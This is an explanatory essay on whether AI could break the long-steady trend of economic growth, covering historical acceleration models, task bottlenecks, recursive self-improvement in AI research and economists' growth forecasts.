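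Long-run growth has been only partly steady. In Gordon's figures, output per hour grew a percentage point faster between 1920 and 1970 than in the 50 years before. Growth in GDP per person sped up by less because people were working fewer hours. Computers later added about 1.3 points to productivity growth for ten years. A great invention can therefore raise growth by about a point for one to five decades. If AI does the same, growth in GDP per person might rise to about 3 percent for a time. But no invention since 1870 has raised growth in the most advanced economies to even 5 percent for long.

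Steady growth doesn't show that inventions have no effect on the growth rate. If ideas are getting harder to find, the economy may have needed electricity and computers just to keep growing at 2 percent. AI could be the next such invention, and growth might fall without it.

Patel objected that AI could replace labour itself, which earlier inventions never did across the whole economy. If he is right, the history of electricity and computers is weak evidence about AI. Karpathy's comparison is good if AI remains a tool that makes workers more productive.

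### What 150 steady years are worth as evidence

Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, puts a probability on an event that has not happened yet. It assumes that the yearly chance of the event is constant and that, before looking at the record, every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After n years without a break in the growth trend, the chance of at least one break in the next m years is

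m / (n + m + 1)

With 150 steady years behind us, the chance of a break in the next 20 is 20/171, or about 12 percent. The answer depends on where the count begins:

| First year counted | Breaks in the record | Chance of a break in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1876 | None | 12 percent |
| 1947 | None | 20 percent |
| 1973 | None | 27 percent |
| 1700 | One, the Industrial Revolution | 11 percent |
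| 8000 BCE | One, the Industrial Revolution | 0.4 percent |

The last two rows use the version of the rule for a record with one break.

Each of these starting dates biases the estimate. A count from 1876 begins just after growth settled down, so it leaves out the earlier upheaval. A count from 1973 treats the productivity slowdown as a break, which is reasonable for output per hour but less so for GDP per person. The longest record gives the lowest probability, but it would have misled people just as the Industrial Revolution was beginning. Someone in 1750 who applied the rule to nearly 10,000 years of slow growth would have put the chance of a break within a century at about 1 percent.

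The rule also covers breaks of any size in either direction. A lasting fall to 1 percent growth or a rise to 3 percent would count, so on this reasoning the chance of a jump to 30 percent must be well below 12 percent. But the rule uses no information about AI. It gives a reasonable starting estimate for someone who knows only the growth record, and evidence about what AI can do should change that estimate.

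### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The steady trend covers a small part of economic history. In the data Davidson uses, annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years, and the second took about 500.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In a poor farming society, better technology feeds more people instead of making each person richer, so the population grows as fast as technology allows. More people also have more ideas. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, population P follows

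growth of P = c × P, which gives P = 1 / (c × (T − t))

where c is a constant, t is the date and T is a date at which the formula makes population infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Kremer found that population growth did rise roughly in line with population for most of history. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The ranking fits the theory, but it rests on a handful of regions that also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

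Forecasts from such a curve can fail badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same formula to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees separate jumps in the same history where Kremer sees continuous acceleration. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If another jump were as large as the last one, output would double every three months. But Hanson's pattern contains only two jumps, which is very little evidence for the size or date of a third.

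David Roodman, Davidson's colleague, fitted a power law to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, and his curve reaches infinity in 2047. On such a curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the number of years left. If growth was 0.3 percent in 1400, with 647 years to go, it should have been about 1.3 percent in 1900 and 9 percent in 2026. The Industrial Revolution raised actual growth to about twice the predicted rate soon after 1900, but growth has risen more slowly than the curve predicts over the past century and is now about a third of the predicted rate.

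Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2020 that the ancient data cannot support these curves. Most ancient population figures are rough guesses, and the output figures are calculated by multiplying them by another guess, income per person. A long period of slow, roughly constant growth followed by one jump fits the reliable part of the record about as well as continuous acceleration does. If the Industrial Revolution was a single event with its own causes, there is less reason to expect another jump in growth.

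Garfinkel's objection weakens the case for a curve that points to a particular decade, but the evidence that growth jumped is much better. Income per person in Western Europe and the United States grew about eight times as fast from 1820 to the end of the nineteenth century as it had in the three centuries before, so a growth rate can last for centuries and then change a great deal. Davidson puts more weight on the steady trend when forecasting the near future, because its data are recent and better, and more weight on the longer record when forecasting the distant future.

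### How AI could restart the old feedback loop

Davidson explains both the long acceleration of growth and its later steady rate of 2 percent with one theory. For most of history, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended in the leading economies around 1880, because richer families began to have fewer children. Since then, growth has depended on a rising number of researchers, which has roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

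AI could restore the loop if it can do the work of researchers and other workers. Society could then turn extra output into extra AI systems, much as it once turned extra food into extra people. A simple version shows what follows. Suppose machines can do all work, so that output depends only on capital and technology. This is the AK model again, except that A now rises as research advances:

growth of Y = growth of K + growth of A

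Better technology makes each machine produce more, so the same saving rate pays for more new machines. Some of those machines do research, which improves technology further.

As in the Solow example, households save 24 percent of output, capital starts at three times annual output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Suppose also that research effort grows in line with output and that each 1 percent improvement in technology lowers research productivity by 3 percent, which is close to the estimate for the American economy.

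| Years after machines can do all work | Yearly growth of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 percent |
| 20 | 8 percent |
| 40 | 18 percent |
| 48 | 30 percent |

In this example, falling research productivity delays explosive growth but does not prevent it. Growth also starts modestly, because new machines still cost a lot compared with what they produce. If capital were worth only one year's output, the capital stock would grow by 19 percent a year from the start. Output becomes infinite after about 60 years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as land, energy or raw materials, must slow growth before then.

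The same theory predicts stagnation if AI never replaces researchers, because slower population growth slows research, as in Jones's semi-endogenous theory. Davidson therefore finds both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century. His theory predicts a slowdown in an economy that still relies on human researchers, so a slowdown since 1973 is not evidence against his mechanism.

Economists who have forecast growth to 2100 mostly disagree with him. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, the average forecast for growth in income per person was 2.1 percent a year, and every expert was at least 90 percent sure that it would average less than 5 percent. But the survey gave them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation,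 and judged that most were unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

### Tasks that stay slow

The example above assumes that machines can do everything. If a few tasks still need people, those tasks may hold back the whole economy. The economist William Baumol described a version of this problem in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories make far more per worker. Musicians' pay must keep up with factory pay, or nobody would become a musician, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Activities whose productivity grows slowly therefore take up a growing share of spending, as in the shift to services that Vollrath describes.

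Suppose every product needs an hour of design and an hour of assembly, and AI makes design a thousand times faster. If the designers move to assembly, the firm makes about twice as much as before. Another thousandfold improvement in design would add almost nothing, because each product would still need an hour of assembly.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary draft, call such remaining tasks weak links. Their results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At 0 every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as in the design example. At 1 or above, the economy could manage without some tasks altogether. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes,

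new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With s and σ both at one half, output again doubles. This assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the automated tasks do no other work. If they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks and are as useful there as anyone else, the gain is larger by a further factor of 1/(1 − s).

| Share of the economy made free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move |
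|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| One third (half of all paid work) | 1.19 times | 1.78 times | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
| One half | 1.35 times | 2.69 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times | 72 times | 20 times | 400 times |

Jones and Tonetti argue that even dramatic automation has small effects, using the columns in which displaced workers don't move to other work. They prefer a σ of 0.3 and assume that cognitive work is a third of the economy, so making all of it free raises output by only 19 percent. If displaced workers do find other useful work, the gain is 78 percent, so that assumption matters as much as the elasticity.

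Even a doubling of output would be large by historical standards. If it took 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, far more than electricity did. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Partial automation of this kind would raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate, though the gain could be the largest of its kind on record.

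### What weak links imply for the trend

Jones and Tonetti also use this framework to explain past growth. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened. On this account, the steady trend depended on machines taking over more work. The estimates are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call heroic.

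In two simulations of the future, AI can automate research as well as production. If automation continues as it has in private business, annual growth rises from 2.0 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above the old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes in this second simulation become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The second simulation starts with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is not yet on that path.

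The slow case is less secure than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise each simulation in a number, Φ, which measures how strongly ideas and capital feed back into further growth. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, it settles at

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. Φ is 2.06 in the computer case and 0.95 in the ordinary one, only just below the threshold. With their assumed population growth of 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy would take far longer than a century to get there. A Φ of 0.8 implies only 4 percent. If the population stopped growing, both would fall to zero. A small error in the estimate could therefore turn stagnation into an explosion, or the reverse.

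Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the assumption that the economy has a fixed set of essential tasks, and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The objection has some force, though it doesn't require nearly so bold a forecast. Supermarkets replaced the clerk who fetched goods from behind a counter by letting customers fetch their own, so the clerk's task didn't have to be automated. If firms can redesign work like this, σ will be higher over decades than in any one year. Jones and Tonetti argue that most new tasks are new ways of doing old ones, such as tilling a field with a tractor instead of an ox. Neither view settles how many tasks people will still have to do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

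Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only when AI has taken over the vast majority of tasks, so the large gains come late. In research, for example, a computer inverts matrices extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Jones's argument, while accepting that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

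### Whether AI research already feeds itself

The loop could also start within AI research, long before machines can do all other work. A better algorithm makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next algorithm. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would make progress accelerate with no additional researchers or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

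progress per unit of research × extra research from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms

If the product exceeds 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

The first quantity is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises the effective amount of research by more than about 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

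To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent a point. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made them about nine times as productive. On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

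The margin is narrower than it appears from the two percentages, because the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress covers only a model's initial training. Published estimates that include later improvements range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. At 10 times, with research effort still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the feedback would already be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains. Technical workers in another survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which works out at only 2 to 4 percent per point. Engineering is also only one part of research. Acceleration had probably not become self-sustaining by September 2026, but the evidence is too weak to rule it out.

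Weak links could also stop the loop. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other work outside the final training of its models. If experiments need more chips than companies can obtain, smarter AI researchers will still have to wait for results. AI may also improve only the algorithms whose results are easy to check. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, overall efficiency only doubles, as in the design example. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

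They also separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce things other people want. AI research could accelerate for some time while the rest of the economy hardly changed. Sales of AI services already pay for more chips and data, too, so a company's growth can speed up AI development before it visibly affects national output.

### What economists forecast

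Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft, compares 14 forecasts published since 2023. Twelve expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. Some of them, with the two exceptions, are:

| Forecast | Growth | What the forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu (2024) | TFP growth 0.07 points higher | AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years |
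| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 0.15 points higher | AI affects about 10 percent of GDP, later 15 percent |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) | 0.7 to 1.3 points higher | Wider use than Acemoglu expects, or gains like those from electricity or computers |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Labour productivity growth 1.5 points higher | Businesses adopt AI widely, and it can replace up to a quarter of current work |
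| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) | 18 percent in total | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) | 30 percent in total for the world by 2035 | Society invests vast sums in computing because the returns are so high |

Cunningham lists the last two figures as additions to normal growth, but they are total growth rates.

Acemoglu gets his low figure by multiplying a few estimates. He estimates that AI can help with 20 percent of tasks and that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. Labour costs in these tasks fall by 27 percent. Adjusted for labour's share of total costs, this saving raises TFP by about 0.7 percent over the decade. Aghion and Bunel put different estimates into the same formula and get a gain almost that large every year. Neither calculation is much help in forecasting transformative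 AI, because both leave out the possibility that AI speeds up invention or takes over most work.

Korinek and Suh build their model around that possibility. Tasks differ in how much computing they require, and AI takes over harder ones as computing power grows. In their business-as-usual scenario, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, so people always have work that machines cannot do. In the baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence, AI can do even the hardest task after 20 years. Growth rises to about 18 percent a year, while wages fall by about 85 percent because machines can do whatever people do. In the aggressive scenario, AI reaches that point in five years, and output grows by about 19 percent a year, doubling every four years. Growth therefore takes off much sooner in the aggressive scenario than in the baseline but becomes only slightly faster, and it stays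 below Davidson's threshold of 30 percent in both.

GATE predicts 30 percent growth, but its results are a poor guide to when that might happen. In the model, the best policy for 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI, roughly a fifth of world output, but actual investment was far lower. Ege Erdil, the lead author, does not expect 30 percent growth in the United States over ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the most detailed survey of opinion, questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described several scenarios for AI in 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI runs research laboratories with some human help and completes programming tasks that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every software engineer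 and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 percent chance and the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance.

The median economist nevertheless expected total American output to grow by only 2.5 percent a year. The accompanying working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, compares this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. If the population grows by 0.3 percent a year, as the Congressional Budget Office expects, growth of 2.5 percent means about 2.2 percent per person, close to the old trend.

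In the rapid scenario, the economists' growth forecast rises to 3.5 percent, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent for 2050. By then output would be 25 percent higher than in their main forecast, which is a small gain given how much machines can do in this scenario. With a σ of 0.3, making a third of the economy free would raise output by 78 percent if the displaced workers found other jobs. So besides bottlenecks, the economists must expect slow adoption or many people leaving work. They expect labour force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent by 2050 in this scenario, and attribute about half of the fall to AI.

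### Extrapolating AI's own progress

Trends in AI's abilities, which people who distrust GDP trends often extrapolate instead, are just as sensitive to the starting date. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 197 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

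| Forecast period | Growth of time horizon at a 197-day doubling | Growth at an 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6-fold | 17-fold |
| 3 years | 47-fold | about 5,000-fold |

After three years the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 100, though both use the same measurements. The recent trend may be the better guide if companies have found new methods that keep working. But it may also be a temporary spurt, like the productivity boom of 1995–2004. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made recent horizons up to 20 percent too long. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months, which is slower than METR's recent trend but much faster than its long-run one.

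METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria. They resemble what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow abilities, and a longer horizon on them doesn't necessarily mean equal progress in running a hospital ward or negotiating a contract.

### Why GDP may lag behind capability

Even broad and rapid progress in AI might take years to show in GDP. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the past three years. On average they expected it to raise their firm's productivity by 1.4 percent in total over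 the next three years.

GDP also weights each product by what people spend on it. Suppose AI takes over work that accounts for 10 percent of spending and cuts its price by 90 percent. If customers then buy twice as much of it, their spending on it falls to a fifth of what it was, or about 2 percent of the total. Doubling that output again adds about 2 percent to GDP instead of 10. The tasks at which AI improves fastest can therefore contribute less and less to measured growth, as their share of spending shrinks and the share going to slower-improving work rises, which is Baumol's effect.

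Slow GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that transformative AI is far away. Jones and Tonetti extend the pattern of private business into two possible futures. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In the other, people always do 3 percent of tasks and growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year. Yet the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.
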